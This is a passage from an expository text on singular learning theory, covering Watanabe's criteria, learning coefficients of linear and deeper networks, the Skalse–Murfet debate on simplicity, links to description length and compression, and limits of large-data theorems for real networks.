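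### Estimating error and free energy from data

λ and ν depend on the true distribution, so nobody can calculate them in advance for real data. Watanabe devised two criteria that require only the training data and samples from a posterior.

The widely applicable information criterion, WAIC, estimates the loss on new data by taking the sum of variances that defines ν, dividing it by n, and adding the result to the training loss. The loss of the averaged predictions is 2ν/n lower on the training data than on new data, and the sum has an expected value of 2ν, so the added term corrects for the difference on average. For a regular model that can represent the truth, WAIC agrees with Akaike's criterion, which adds d/n to the training loss of the best fit.

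WAIC is right on average, but when an unlucky sample makes the actual excess loss larger than usual, WAIC's estimate of it is smaller than usual. Watanabe shows that the two add up to almost exactly 2λ/n for every large data set.

The widely applicable Bayesian information criterion, WBIC, estimates the free energy by averaging nL_n(w) over the posterior at inverse temperature β = 1/log n. In the noise-free calculation, the average excess loss at inverse temperature β is λ/(nβ). Multiplying by n and setting β = 1/log n gives λ log n, which is exactly the penalty in the free energy. Watanabe tested WBIC on linear networks with six inputs, six outputs and one to six hidden neurons. Each of the 100 data sets had 500 examples from a network with three hidden neurons, and WBIC selected three every time.

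### How regions of weight space compete

The same derivation applies to each region of weight space separately. A region's free energy is nL + λ log n plus smaller terms, where L is the lowest loss in the region and λ is its learning coefficient. The region's share of the posterior is proportional to e to the power of minus its free energy.

If two regions both contain perfect solutions, their losses cancel and only λ matters. The loss w²(w − 1)⁴ has λ = 1/2 at w = 0 and λ = 1/4 at w = 1. With a uniform prior, the odds in favour of the region around w = 1 grow as n^(1/4) and reach about ten to one at n = 10,000.

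If the losses differ, free energy trades off accuracy against complexity. Suppose the simpler of two regions has a λ smaller by 5 but a loss higher by 0.01. The higher loss raises its free energy by 0.01n, and the smaller λ lowers it by 5 log n.

| Examples n | Extra loss, 0.01n | Saving in penalty, 5 log n | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 31.1 | 2 × 10¹¹ to 1 for the simpler region |
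| 1,000 | 10 | 34.5 | 5 × 10¹⁰ to 1 for the simpler region |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | even |
| 10,000 | 100 | 46.1 | 3 × 10²³ to 1 for the accurate region |

The loss term grows in proportion to n and the penalty only as log n, so the more accurate region always ends up with the higher posterior probability. The switch is fairly abrupt, with the odds going from 100 to 1 for the simpler region to 100 to 1 against it over roughly 1,000 examples. Watanabe calls such changes phase transitions. If the accurate region contains the truth, chance differences between data sets typically move the crossing point by about 1,000 examples in either direction, and the constant terms omitted from this calculation could move it further.

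The region with the larger share of the posterior does not always predict better. Within a region, the expected loss of averaged predictions is L + λ/n. The simpler region's λ/n is lower by 5/n and its L is higher by 0.01, so it predicts better only up to n = 500. Between 500 and about 4,170 examples, it predicts worse but still holds almost all of the posterior. The free energy sums the loss on every example since the first, so the simpler region's early advantage persists after its predictions become worse. Levine notes that the posterior concentrates on the solutions with the best expected predictions, but that holds among solutions that all fit the truth exactly.

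### The conditions of the theorem

Watanabe proves the free energy formula under these conditions:

- The weights lie in a closed, bounded region with a best setting in its interior, and the prior is well behaved there.
- The logarithm of the ratio between the best distribution in the model and the distribution at w is an analytic function of w.
- The model can represent the true distribution, or it meets a weaker requirement called relatively finite variance.
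- The examples are independent draws from one source, and their number grows while the model, including d, stays fixed.

The requirement on the prior excludes densities that vanish too fast at a perfect solution. Watanabe gives the example of a density proportional to e^(−1/|w|²), for which the errors may not be proportional to 1/n. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) mentions a further assumption, usually left implicit, that every setting must give non-zero probability to anything that can actually happen. Otherwise the logarithm is infinite.

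ReLU networks can break the second condition. Murfet and colleagues consider a single ReLU neuron whose bias b should be zero, with inputs spread evenly between −N and N. Its excess loss is proportional to b²N − ⅔b³ when b is positive and b²N − ⅓b³ when b is negative, so the third derivative jumps at zero and the function is not analytic. However, Watanabe notes that the theory still holds if the loss is an analytic function times a positive one, and here it is b² times a positive factor. Nobody has shown that the loss of every ReLU network has this form, but Murfet and colleagues got nearly the same estimates of λ for small ReLU networks as for networks with a smooth approximation to ReLU.

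The third condition, relatively finite variance, is harder to check. It requires the average square of the log ratio to be at most a constant times K(w). This holds whenever the model can represent the truth, and also when the best setting is unique and the loss around it is a quadratic bowl. It can fail when the model is singular and cannot represent the truth, which is presumably usual for a neural network on real data.

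For example, suppose a coin is fair, and the two best settings of a model give heads a probability of 0.4 and 0.6. Their population losses are equal, but each toss changes the difference between their training losses by 0.405 in one direction or the other. After 10,000 tosses this difference is typically about 40, whereas a difference of one in λ changes the penalty λ log n by only 9.2. Which setting gets more of the posterior then depends mostly on luck. The simpler region in the worked example could have a similar problem, because it can't represent the truth either, so its penalty relies on the variance condition.

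*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the formula to independent examples from different distributions, and to reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards.

Holding d fixed matters because the theorem doesn't specify how many examples are needed for the formula to be accurate. For a regular model with as many weights per example as the small Inception network, the formula would give an error λ/n of about 16.5, but a model that assigns equal probability to ten classes never has an error above 2.3. In Watanabe's limit, the examples eventually far outnumber the weights, and a network could no longer memorise random labels.

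### How non-identifiability helps

λ is at most d/2 when the model can represent the truth and the prior is positive at the perfect solutions. With enough data, a singular model therefore predicts at least as well on average as a regular model with the same number of weights. This comparison can be misleading, though. The model abx has an error of about 1/(2n), half that of a regular model with two weights, but ax has the same error with only one weight. The redundancy makes the second weight nearly free without making the predictions better than those of the smaller model.

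More usefully, λ adapts to the true function. A single neuron a·tanh(bx + c₀) has λ = 1/2 if the true function is zero and λ = 3/2 if representing the true function requires the neuron. The same model therefore has a third of the error in the simpler case, without anyone specifying which case applies. In the linear networks that Watanabe used to test WBIC, going from three to six hidden neurons doubles the number of weights from 36 to 72, but λ rises only from 13.5 to 17. A network much larger than necessary therefore predicts only slightly worse than the smallest adequate one.

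This benefit depends on the prior as well as the architecture. The density of Jeffreys' prior is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher matrix, so it is zero at singularities, and λ is at least d/2 under this prior. For the tanh neuron with a true function of zero, the density is proportional to a² near a = 0, which raises λ from 1/2 to 3/2. Watanabe recommends this prior when the aim is to identify the true model rather than to predict well, because a low penalty on surplus weights makes the smallest correct model harder to identify.

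None of these results describes SGD, because the proofs do not involve the path of training. Some researchers treat SGD as an approximate sampler from the posterior. Even if it sampled exactly, the expected error of the trained network would be (λ + ν)/n, not λ/n.

The theorem also covers only new data from the same source as the training data. Levine points out that two solutions can agree on that source and behave differently elsewhere. We cannot tell from a small λ whether a network has learned the intended rule or a shortcut that gives the same answers on the training distribution.

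## Exact calculations and the dispute over what "simple" means

A solution with a small learning coefficient λ has a large neighbourhood of near-optimal weights and gives a Bayesian learner a low error, but it is not necessarily simple in any ordinary sense. λ and simplicity are easiest to compare in networks whose λ can be calculated exactly. The best-understood examples are linear networks, which have no activation functions and so only multiply their input by a matrix. The rank of that matrix is a reasonable measure of complexity because it is the number of independent combinations of the inputs that affect the output.

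### Two-layer linear networks

Take a network with M inputs, H hidden units and N outputs. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A and the second multiplies the result by a matrix B, so the network computes BAx. Suppose the true function is a matrix of rank r, with r at most H. In 2005 Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe published λ for every combination of these sizes. When H + r is at most M + N, and M and N differ by at most H − r, their formula reduces to

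λ = MN/2 − (M + N − H − r)²/8,

plus 1/8 if M + N + H + r is odd. The multiplicity m is 2 in the odd case and 1 otherwise.

The network has four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs, so it has 32 weights. A regular model with 32 weights would have λ = 16. The table compares this network with a wider one and with the smallest network that can represent each target, which has r hidden units.

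| Rank of the target | λ, 4 hidden units | m, 4 hidden units | λ, r hidden units | λ, 8 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 3.5 | 8 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 8 |

In the network with four hidden units, lower-rank targets have smaller coefficients, except that ranks 3 and 4 tie. Rank 3 still has more volume than rank 4, by a logarithmic factor, because its multiplicity is larger. The volume claim therefore holds for this network if rank is the measure of simplicity.

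Counting dimensions explains the value of 6 for the zero function. The network computes zero whenever B maps every output of A to zero. One way is to set A to zero and leave B free, which fixes 16 weights and gives λ = 8. In a larger set of solutions, A and B both have rank 2, and B maps exactly the two-dimensional space of A's outputs to zero. This set has 20 dimensions, and the loss rises quadratically in the remaining 12, so λ = 6.

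The network with r hidden units has a lower expected error whenever r is below 4, because the rank is set in advance rather than estimated from the data. For the zero function, the first network has no weights and makes no error, while the network with four hidden units has an expected error of about 6/n.

The last column is less favourable to the volume claim. With eight hidden units, λ is 8 for every rank, so the exponent no longer distinguishes simple targets from complicated ones. The network can now compute the zero function with both layers at full rank, because B only has to map the four hidden directions that A uses to zero. For typical solutions, the 16 entries of BA then impose 16 independent conditions on the weights, as they do for any other target. The volumes at a fixed tolerance can still differ, but only through the constant c.

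### Deeper linear networks

In a 2024 paper, Aoyagi extended the calculation to linear networks of any depth. *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) states the main assumption, which is that the true function is linear and has rank at most the width of the narrowest layer. The network can therefore represent it exactly.

If every layer is w units wide and there are at least w − r layers of weights, Aoyagi's formula simplifies to

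λ = r(2w − r)/2 + (w − r)(w − r + 1)/4.

For layers four units wide and a target of zero, λ is 6 with two layers, 5.5 with three and 5 with four or more. For rank 1, λ falls from 7 to 6.5 when a third layer is added, and for ranks 2 to 4 it does not change. Extra depth therefore strengthens the preference for low rank, but only up to the fourth layer. A network of this width with 100 layers has 1,600 weights, and λ is still at most 8. As in the two-layer case, making every hidden layer at least eight units wide gives λ = 8 for every rank.

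Nobody knows the exact λ of a large language model. Lau and colleagues describe deep linear networks as the most realistic setting in which exact values are available, and they use these networks to check their method of estimating λ. Aoyagi's *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) lists exact results for a few other models, including restricted Boltzmann machines, and also considers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) concerns bounds instead of exact values.

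### Skalse's polynomial

In November 2023 Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that a small λ has no necessary connection with simplicity. Skalse's example is a model with 15 weights that computes polynomials of degree up to four:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴.

In one example, the only training point is (1, 1). The functions 1, x and x⁴ all fit it, and most people would guess the constant. Skalse argued that x⁴ has a smaller λ because more directions in weight space leave it unchanged, so a Bayesian learner would prefer the more complicated function. If so, the same construction with 500,000 weights and 50,000 examples should generalise badly, even though Watanabe's theorems apply to it.

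The calculation does not support this example. With only the point (1, 1) to fit, λ is 1/2 at every perfect solution, because a change in θ₁ can offset a small change in any other weight. To compare the functions themselves, suppose that the inputs vary and that each function in turn is the true one. The loss then behaves like a sum of squared errors in the five coefficients, and the coefficients share no weights, so their contributions to λ add. Each coefficient contributes 1/2, whether or not its true value is zero, so every polynomial in the model has λ = 5/2.

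Only the multiplicity m differs. A product of k weights adds k − 1 to m if its true value is zero, and nothing otherwise, so m = 11 for the constant function and m = 7 for x⁴. As the tolerance ε shrinks, the ratio of the volume around the constant to the volume around x⁴ grows as (log 1/ε)⁴, so the simpler function still has the larger volume when ε is small enough.

However, the objection still holds for a different model. Consider f(x) = (1 + u³)g(x), where u is the only weight and g is any fixed function, however contrived. The model computes g at u = 0, where the loss rises as u⁶ and λ = 1/6. It computes the zero function at u = −1, where the loss is quadratic and λ = 1/2. A designer can thus give any function a small coefficient.

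Skalse concluded that the theory cannot explain generalisation, because it "abstracts away" from the learner's prior and its parameter-function map (the map from weights to functions), and what the learner prefers depends on both. That overstates the case, since λ is calculated from the map and changes with it, as the example with u³ shows. But Watanabe's theorems hold for good and bad maps alike, and do not identify which maps give small coefficients to the functions that occur in practice. The resulting guarantee, which Skalse calls a "Bayesian sleight of hand", is that the learner is expected to do well if the problems it meets resemble those its prior favours.

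Skalse's own explanation is that the parameter-function map of neural networks strongly favours functions with short descriptions, and that training behaves roughly like drawing random weights until some fit the data. Skalse argues that if both are true, singular learning theory is unnecessary.

### The cost of refining a solution

In his reply, Murfet agreed that someone could build a model in which the intuitively simpler function has the larger λ. He said this was not a contradiction because λ does not measure the kind of complexity Skalse had in mind.

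Skalse's intuition is close to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object on a fixed universal computer. This length doesn't depend on any neural network. Murfet described λ as relative to a particular model and to weights that are already almost right. It measures how much more information it takes to make those weights slightly better.

The model (1 + u³)g(x) shows the difference. Near u = 0, where the model approximates g, halving the permitted loss requires about 1/6 of a bit of extra information about u. Near u = −1, where it approximates zero, halving the loss requires about half a bit. Refining an approximation to g therefore takes fewer bits than refining an approximation to zero, even if describing g from scratch would take pages. The coefficient leaves out the length of that description because the designer has already built g into the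 model.

Skalse accepted this distinction and said it was the point of the example. If λ measures something other than ordinary simplicity, a proof that Bayesian learners prefer a small λ does not show that they prefer simple functions. Both sides agreed on the technical facts, and Skalse thought that a small λ probably does go with simplicity in neural networks. That link would be a fact about neural networks, though, and needs separate evidence.

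### Two questions about generalisation

The exchange became more productive when Murfet separated two questions that often share a name. One is how a model with far more weights than it seems to need can generalise at all, when classical criteria such as BIC penalise every weight. The other is why neural networks in particular generalise well on the kinds of data people give them.

Murfet thinks the theory comes close to settling how such generalisation is possible, because λ can be far below BIC's d/2. He listed three questions that remain open: whether the limit of unlimited data is appropriate, how Bayesian error relates to the test error of a trained network, and whether the variance condition in Watanabe's theorem holds in practice. Skalse did not find such generalisation very mysterious to begin with, because an ideal Bayesian would give some prior probability to every computable model,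 so the number of weights would not matter much.

Murfet agreed that the theory has no deep answer to why neural networks succeed with natural data, but argued that it makes the question more precise. The expected loss of a single posterior draw depends on λ, the singular fluctuation ν and the loss of the solution, so one can ask why neural networks have low values of all three on natural data. Any answer has to use a fact about neural networks that does not hold for singular models in general, and the exact results for linear networks are far from providing an answer.

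Skalse agreed that this reduction was relevant and not trivial, but thought the parameter-function map was more promising to study. Murfet also accepted that introductions to the theory had misled some readers into thinking it had already explained why neural networks generalise. At the time, he thought the theory was mainly useful for studying phase transitions and how structure forms during training.

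### Whether counting is enough

A related objection is that ordinary counting already explains a bias towards simple functions. The forum post *My impression of singular learning theory* notes that a computer stores each weight to finite precision, so a network has a finite number of possible weight settings. Some functions correspond to many settings and others to few. If the probability that training reaches a setting depends only on its loss, then among functions that fit equally well, training is more likely to find those with more settings.

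The post also gives a reason to expect such functions to be simple. A simple function needs only some of the stored bits, which leaves the others free to take any value. One commenter added that the idea dates from the 1990s and requires no algebraic geometry.

Another commenter replied with the example of fitting the model abx when the true slope is zero. The settings (0, 0) and (0, 1) compute the same function, so counting settings per function cannot distinguish them. The volume law can, because the origin has more near-optimal weights around it. The post's author answered that counting also picks out the origin if nearly zero slopes count as zero. For example, if both weights are stored in steps of 0.001 and slopes below 0.005 in magnitude count as zero, all 10,201 settings within 0.05 of the origin in each weight compute the zero function, but only about 1,000 of those within 0.05 of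 (0, 1) do.

So the two descriptions largely agree. The commenter gave one reason why it matters which setting training approaches. If training stops when both weights are still 0.1 too high, the slope is 0.01 near the origin and 0.11 near (0, 1). The author still doubted that this explained anything new about how networks generalise. If the continuous picture were essential, the author argued, networks should have generalised worse when engineers moved to less precise numbers, and they did not. That result is weak evidence against the theory, since a solution with a small λ should tolerate rounding well.

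The objection does refute any claim that the bias itself comes from algebraic geometry, because counting produces the bias and the volume definition of λ needs only calculus. The theory adds the rate at which the count changes as more data tighten the tolerance, and a way to calculate that rate. This is useful for the linear networks, where it would be hard to guess from counting alone that the preference for low rank disappears from the exponent at eight hidden units. But neither approach proves that functions with many settings are simple. The argument about spare bits assumes an architecture flexible enough to leave the surplus weights unused.

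### Description length

Several results connect λ to message length, which is closer to what most people mean by simplicity. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) consider a sender who wants to transmit n examples to a receiver, where both already share a network architecture. The sender first identifies a prediction rule to some precision, then encodes the examples using that rule's predictions, with shorter codes for more likely examples.

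Specifying the rule more precisely takes more bits but shortens the encoding of the examples, and the best compromise is a loss tolerance of order 1/n. Urdshals and colleagues give each rule a code whose length is minus the logarithm of the fraction of weight space within this tolerance of it, so rules that fill more volume get shorter codes. By the volume law, this length is the penalty in Watanabe's free energy formula, λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, plus a bounded term. They prove that the whole message is longer by the same amount than the ideal message from a sender who knew the true distribution. With 10,000 examples, the leading term λ log n is about 80 bits for λ = 6 and about 213 bits for λ = 16. The proof assumes that the model can represent the truth, that there are finitely many possible examples, and that the model always gives each of them at least some fixed positive probability.

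This theorem makes Murfet's point precise, but it does not remove Skalse's objection. The code is short when the rule is simple relative to the shared architecture. For example, if the sender and receiver share the model (1 + u³)g(x), the message that identifies g is short because the receiver already has g.

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* considers a setting where the model must be described too. Ray Solomonoff's universal distribution assigns a string of data a probability by summing 2^(−length) over all programs whose output begins with that string. Data that a short program can produce therefore get a high probability, and the negative logarithm of the probability acts as a code length.

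The proof constructs a program that imitates a Bayesian model. The program draws weights at random from the prior, a few binary digits at a time, and generates examples from them. Before each new example it specifies the weights more finely, so that rounding changes the log probability of the t-th example by at most 1/t². These errors add up to at most π²/6, or about 1.64, however long the program runs. The probability the program gives to any data set is therefore within a factor of about 5.2 of the Bayesian one. Since Solomonoff's sum includes this program, the universal code length is at most the model's free energy, with its penalty of λ log n, plus a constant. The constant includes the length of the model's description, so a contrived g now adds to the bound.

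The result is only an upper bound. If the true function has a short description, such as a slope of exactly 1, a program can state it directly. This adds a fixed number of bits, which is less than λ log n when the number of examples n is large. A small λ therefore guarantees a fairly short code for the data, given a model with a short description, but a large λ does not rule out a short code. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, which concerns the fixed length of a rule's description, λ concerns how the number of bits needed to specify the rule grows with the amount of data.

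### Programs that tolerate errors

Programs that compute the same function in different ways can also have different coefficients. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) studies this with Turing machines, abstract computers that follow a table of rules. A universal Turing machine reads another machine's table from a tape and simulates it. Murfet and Troiani let the universal machine misread each entry of the table with some probability and treat these probabilities as the weights of a statistical model. An ordinary program is then a point in weight space where every error probability is zero.

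Changing a weight slightly introduces a small chance of a particular misreading. If the misreading never affects the output, the loss is flat in that direction. If the program can recover from any single misreading, a wrong answer requires at least two, so the chance of a wrong answer grows as the square of the error probability or more slowly. The loss scales as the square of that chance, so it rises at most as the fourth power of the error probability. A weight with a quartic loss contributes 1/4 to λ instead of 1/2. In general, a program that corrects any C of d possible errors has λ of at most d/(2(C + 1)).

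Murfet and Troiani's worked example is a machine that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. Its table allows 30 single-entry errors. They run the machine for two steps on each of six short strings and find that 24 of the errors never change the answer on their own. In two combinations of the remaining six, the errors cancel each other's effects to second order. The loss is therefore curved in only four of the 30 directions.

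*Simple versus Short* concludes that a Bayesian preference for small λ favours programs that are "simple" partly in the sense of being robust, not just short. Two programs of equal length that fit the data equally well can get different posterior probabilities because one recovers from errors and the other does not.

The evidence for that is still limited. The bound for error correction applies only when the other errors are switched off. In the worked example, it gives λ at most 6 for the 24 harmless errors, half the value for a regular model with 24 weights, but it does not cover all 30 errors. Adding error correction to a program also takes extra instructions, which the universal machine can also misread, so it need not lower λ overall. The geometry also depends on the choice of universal machine, how errors spread through the computation and the number of steps. Murfet and Troiani expect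 that the smaller terms in the free energy may matter for programs as well.

### Compressing trained language models

Urdshals and colleagues also tested whether λ predicts how far one can compress a real network. Suppose we round every weight to a grid with the same spacing. If a cell of the grid may be no larger in volume than the region where the loss rises by at most ε, the number of bits needed per weight is roughly

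(λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

They present this as an informal argument, and it has a gap because a cell with the right volume may still have the wrong shape. For the loss a² on two weights, the near-optimal region is a long strip, and a square with the same area extends past both sides of the strip.

The experiments used Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, all trained on the same data in the same order. At many points during training, Urdshals and colleagues rounded the model's weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. They compared the number of rounding levels the model needed when the loss reached this threshold with λ̂, a sampling-based estimate of the local learning coefficient.

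Models with a larger λ̂ needed more levels. Over a large range of training checkpoints, a straight line fitted the relation with an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect fit, although the fits left out some checkpoints. Other ways of damaging the networks gave less tidy results:

- A cruder rounding method, which did not choose the range of values to minimise the loss, also showed λ̂ and the number of levels rising together, but the straight lines fitted less well.
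- Replacing weight matrices with low-rank approximations mostly worked less well at larger λ̂, but for the largest model the relation flattened late in training.
- Models with a larger λ̂ mostly tolerated less random noise when the noise was proportional to each weight. With noise of a fixed size the pattern was more complicated, probably because the weights themselves change in size during training.
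- Removing attention heads, which are components that move information between words, gave curves too irregular to compare with λ̂.

The close fit for rounding is less decisive than it looks, because in most of the models both λ̂ and the number of levels needed rise steadily during training. Plotting the levels against the training step gives curves of much the same shape as plotting them against λ̂, so any other quantity that grew steadily during training might have fitted about as well. Comparing networks trained for the same number of steps but with different λ̂ would show whether the number of levels depends on λ̂ or on something else that grows during training.

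The tolerance is also far from the limit in which λ is defined. At ε = 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula gives λ/d bits per weight, which is at most half a bit. Even the coarsest rounding in the experiment allows three values per weight, which takes more than one bit, so most of the bits must come from terms the formula leaves out. The rounding results are good evidence that λ̂ and compressibility rise together in these models, but they do not test the formula.

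## Whether the large-data theorems reach real networks

Watanabe's formulas hold for a model of fixed size as the number of examples n grows without limit, whereas real networks have very many weights and a finite amount of data. Large language models are trained on more words than they have weights, but the theorems don't establish how many words per weight are needed for the formulas to be accurate.

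The free energy formula has a remainder that stays bounded as n grows but can be larger for bigger models. If two solutions fit the data equally well, the one with the smaller learning coefficient λ has an advantage proportional to log n, which is 10.8 at 50,000 examples and 17.7 at 50 million. A thousand times more data therefore increases the advantage by only 64%, and a difference in the remainders that grew with the number of weights could easily outweigh that advantage.

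Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, proved a bound that holds at every n. Under a condition on the variance of the loss, the average excess loss of weights drawn from a suitably tempered posterior is, with high probability, at most a constant times (λ log n + C)/n. C can depend on the size of the model but not on n.

One of their applications fills in a partly observed matrix by writing it as a product of two thinner matrices. For a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 2 and an inner width of 10, λ is 582, but their estimate of C is of order 200,000. If the unspecified factor in that estimate is one, λ log n becomes the larger term only when n exceeds about 10¹⁴⁸. C is an upper bound, so λ could matter at much smaller n in practice, but the proof doesn't establish that.

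They also cover ReLU networks that are larger than necessary. For these networks, λ is at most half the number of weights in the smallest network that computes the true function. If 26 weights are enough, λ is at most 13, however large the trained network is. The bound again contains a term that is independent of n, and how that term depends on the network's size is unspecified.

### Small errors and large dimensions

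In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (2025), the mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob accepts that Watanabe's formula becomes correct for any given network once the number of training examples, n, is large enough. He argues that real networks are never trained on that much data, and that the large-data limit would miss most of the interesting degeneracy even if they were.

Vaintrob first argues that almost any small change to the loss destroys exact degeneracy. The earlier example of a single neuron, a·tanh(bx + c₀), has λ = 1/2 when the true function is zero, but if the true function is 0.001·tanh(x), all three weights matter and λ = 3/2. Real data presumably never come from a function that a smaller network could compute exactly, so the best setting of a network probably uses every neuron at least slightly. In the large-data limit, λ would then be close to the regular value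 d/2. Redundancy from the architecture, such as the scaling symmetry of ReLU neurons, would survive, but he considers its effect small.

His second point is that the formula's errors can be very large when there are many weights. The two losses on 1,000 weights from the discussion of volume are an example. The loss that ignores 20 of the weights has the smaller λ, but its near-optimal volume is larger only at tolerances below about 10⁻⁹⁵. With n examples, a Bayesian learner's tolerance is about 1/n, so it would need about 10⁹⁵ examples to prefer that loss. If there were 2,000 weights and the loss still ignored only 20, it would need about 10¹⁹⁵.

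The required data therefore grow exponentially with the number of weights in this example. But if the number of ignored weights also doubles, to 40, the requirement stays near 10⁹⁵. Vaintrob also makes a worst-case claim, that guaranteeing the formula holds can take a number of examples exponential in some power of the number of weights. He concedes that worst cases often don't arise in practice, so he relies on two examples to show that the formula fails in cases that matter.

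### Modular addition

The first example is adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a prime P. Researchers use this task to study grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but predicts new examples well only much later. In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) analysed a network with one hidden layer of N neurons that square their inputs. They assumed that the network is trained by noisy gradient descent with weight decay, run long enough to sample from a Bayesian posterior.

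Their method, mean-field theory, comes from physics. In a very wide network each neuron contributes little, so its weights depend on the other neurons only through the network's average error. Given that error, each neuron's weights are an independent draw from the same distribution. This distribution also determines the average error, so one must find an error and a distribution that are consistent with each other.

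The distribution depends on a prior that penalises large weights in proportion to their square, and on the benefit of reducing the network's error, which grows as their fourth power. When the assumed noise in the data, σ², is high, every neuron's weights stay near zero. Lowering σ² has much the same effect as adding data, and it eventually makes a second region favourable, where a neuron responds to a particular frequency in the Fourier decomposition of the task. For N = 1,000 and P = 401, neurons start to occupy the second region at σ² ≈ 0.227, and it dominates by σ² ≈ 0.175. Between these values, some neurons are in each region, and the network's error falls by 30%.

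Vaintrob concludes that, to a first approximation, the free energy is a fixed amount per neuron. This amount comes from integrating over the distribution of a neuron's weights and, unlike λ, need not be rational. The neighbourhood of a singular solution does not determine this amount. The network gives approximately correct answers because the errors of many randomly drawn neurons average out.

A simpler model shows why averaging matters. Let the output be the average of N squared weights, each with a standard normal prior, and let the correct output be 1. The weights that give this output form a sphere with λ = 1/2, so the large-data formula predicts a free-energy penalty of about ½ log n. But when N is large, a random draw from the prior gives an output close to 1, and the noise-free free energy is close to ½ log(1 + 2n/N). With 10,000 weights and 1,000 examples this is 0.09, whereas ½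 log n is 3.5. The large-data formula gives the right rate of growth only when n is much larger than N.

The mean-field result takes a different limit from Watanabe's theorem, so the two don't contradict each other. Rubin and colleagues let the number of neurons grow as the square of the number of examples, so the weights increasingly outnumber the data. Their calculation for P = 401 has about 1.2 million weights and 160,801 examples. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) applies similar methods from physics to two-layer networks, to help narrow the gap between solvable models and practical ones.

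The evidence from modular addition is also less direct than Vaintrob suggests when he says that experiment confirms the prediction. Rubin and colleagues trained networks on a cubic function. For modular addition, they instead solved their equations numerically and found the results consistent with earlier experiments by Andrey Gromov. They also added an unusual weight penalty to separate the frequencies, though they report similar results with a more natural one. The calculation uses all P² pairs as training data, so it describes how the network learns features but not how it predicts unseen pairs.

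### Singular values without a gap

Vaintrob's second example is the two-layer linear network, whose exact coefficients depend on the rank of the target matrix. The rank is the number of non-zero singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its independent directions. Watanabe's formula applies with a low rank only if the remaining singular values are exactly zero and n is much larger than 1/s², where s is the smallest non-zero singular value.

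By contrast, Vaintrob says that most singular values of weight matrices in trained networks roughly follow a power law, in which the i-th largest is proportional to i^(−α), with α around 0.3 to 0.5. Most of the values are small, but none is zero.

The table compares three hypothetical matrices, each with 1,000 singular values. In two of them the values follow different power laws, and in the third 100 values equal one and 900 equal zero. A value counts as effectively zero if it is below 1/√n.

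| Examples n | Effectively zero, α = 0.5 | Effectively zero, α = 0.3 | Effectively zero, exact rank 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 990 | 954 | 900 |
| 30 | 970 | 711 | 900 |
| 100 | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| 300 | 700 | 0 | 900 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 900 |

If the matrix has an exact rank, the count stays the same as n grows and λ has a definite value. Under a power law, the count keeps changing until no effectively zero values remain, so no single rank describes the matrix over a useful range of n. For example, when α = 0.5 and n = 100, the smallest value that counts as non-zero is 0.1 and the next is 0.0995. The condition that n be much larger than 1/s² also fails at s = 0.1, because 1/s² is 100, which equals n.

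The small values also matter together, even when each is negligible. At n = 100, the squares of the 900 effectively zero values add up to about 2.3, or 31% of the matrix's total. If the inputs are uncorrelated and both inputs and noise have variance one, setting all 900 values to zero raises the loss by about 1.15, which is 115 times the tolerance of 1/n.

Vaintrob says that the low-rank formula doesn't even predict how the free energy grows with n in this case. He omits most of the mathematics behind this claim, so he hasn't yet published a proof. He also says the example might be misleading, because the singular values that don't follow the power law could be the important ones, or because matrix factorisation could be a poor model of learning in general.

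He takes the example seriously because of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large networks. LoRA keeps a trained weight matrix fixed and adds a product of two thin matrices to it. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and an inner width of 8, this means training 16,000 weights instead of a million. Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026), in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, studied when LoRA has the same λ as a two-layer linear network. They approximated the pretrained network by a linear function of the change in the adapted layer. The two values of λ agree if every relevant low-rank change affects the output, and can differ if some changes don't. In their experiments on small networks and transformers, layers differed strongly in this respect. Their result supports matrix factorisation as a model of LoRA in layers that meet the condition, but it doesn't remove the difficulty with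 power laws, because λ still depends on an exact rank.

### When an approximate singularity is enough

A natural reply is that a learner with n examples can't detect features of the loss much smaller than 1/n, so a nearly degenerate solution should behave like a degenerate one. A simple version of this can be proved in the noise-free calculation. If two losses never differ by more than η, then e^(−nK) for one is within a factor of e^(nη) of its value for the other, and the free energies differ by at most nη. Up to n = 1/η, replacing the true loss with a simpler, exactly degenerate loss within η of it therefore changes the free energy by at most 1.

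The loss w⁴ + 0.01w² has learning coefficient λ = 1/2 because the quadratic term dominates close to zero, while the degenerate loss w⁴ alone has λ = 1/4. With a broad prior, n times the average excess loss rises towards 1/2 as the number of examples n grows. It is 0.27 at n = 100, 0.37 at n = 10,000 and 0.49 at n = 1,000,000. With a few hundred examples, the coefficient for w⁴ therefore predicts the excess loss better than the exact coefficient does.

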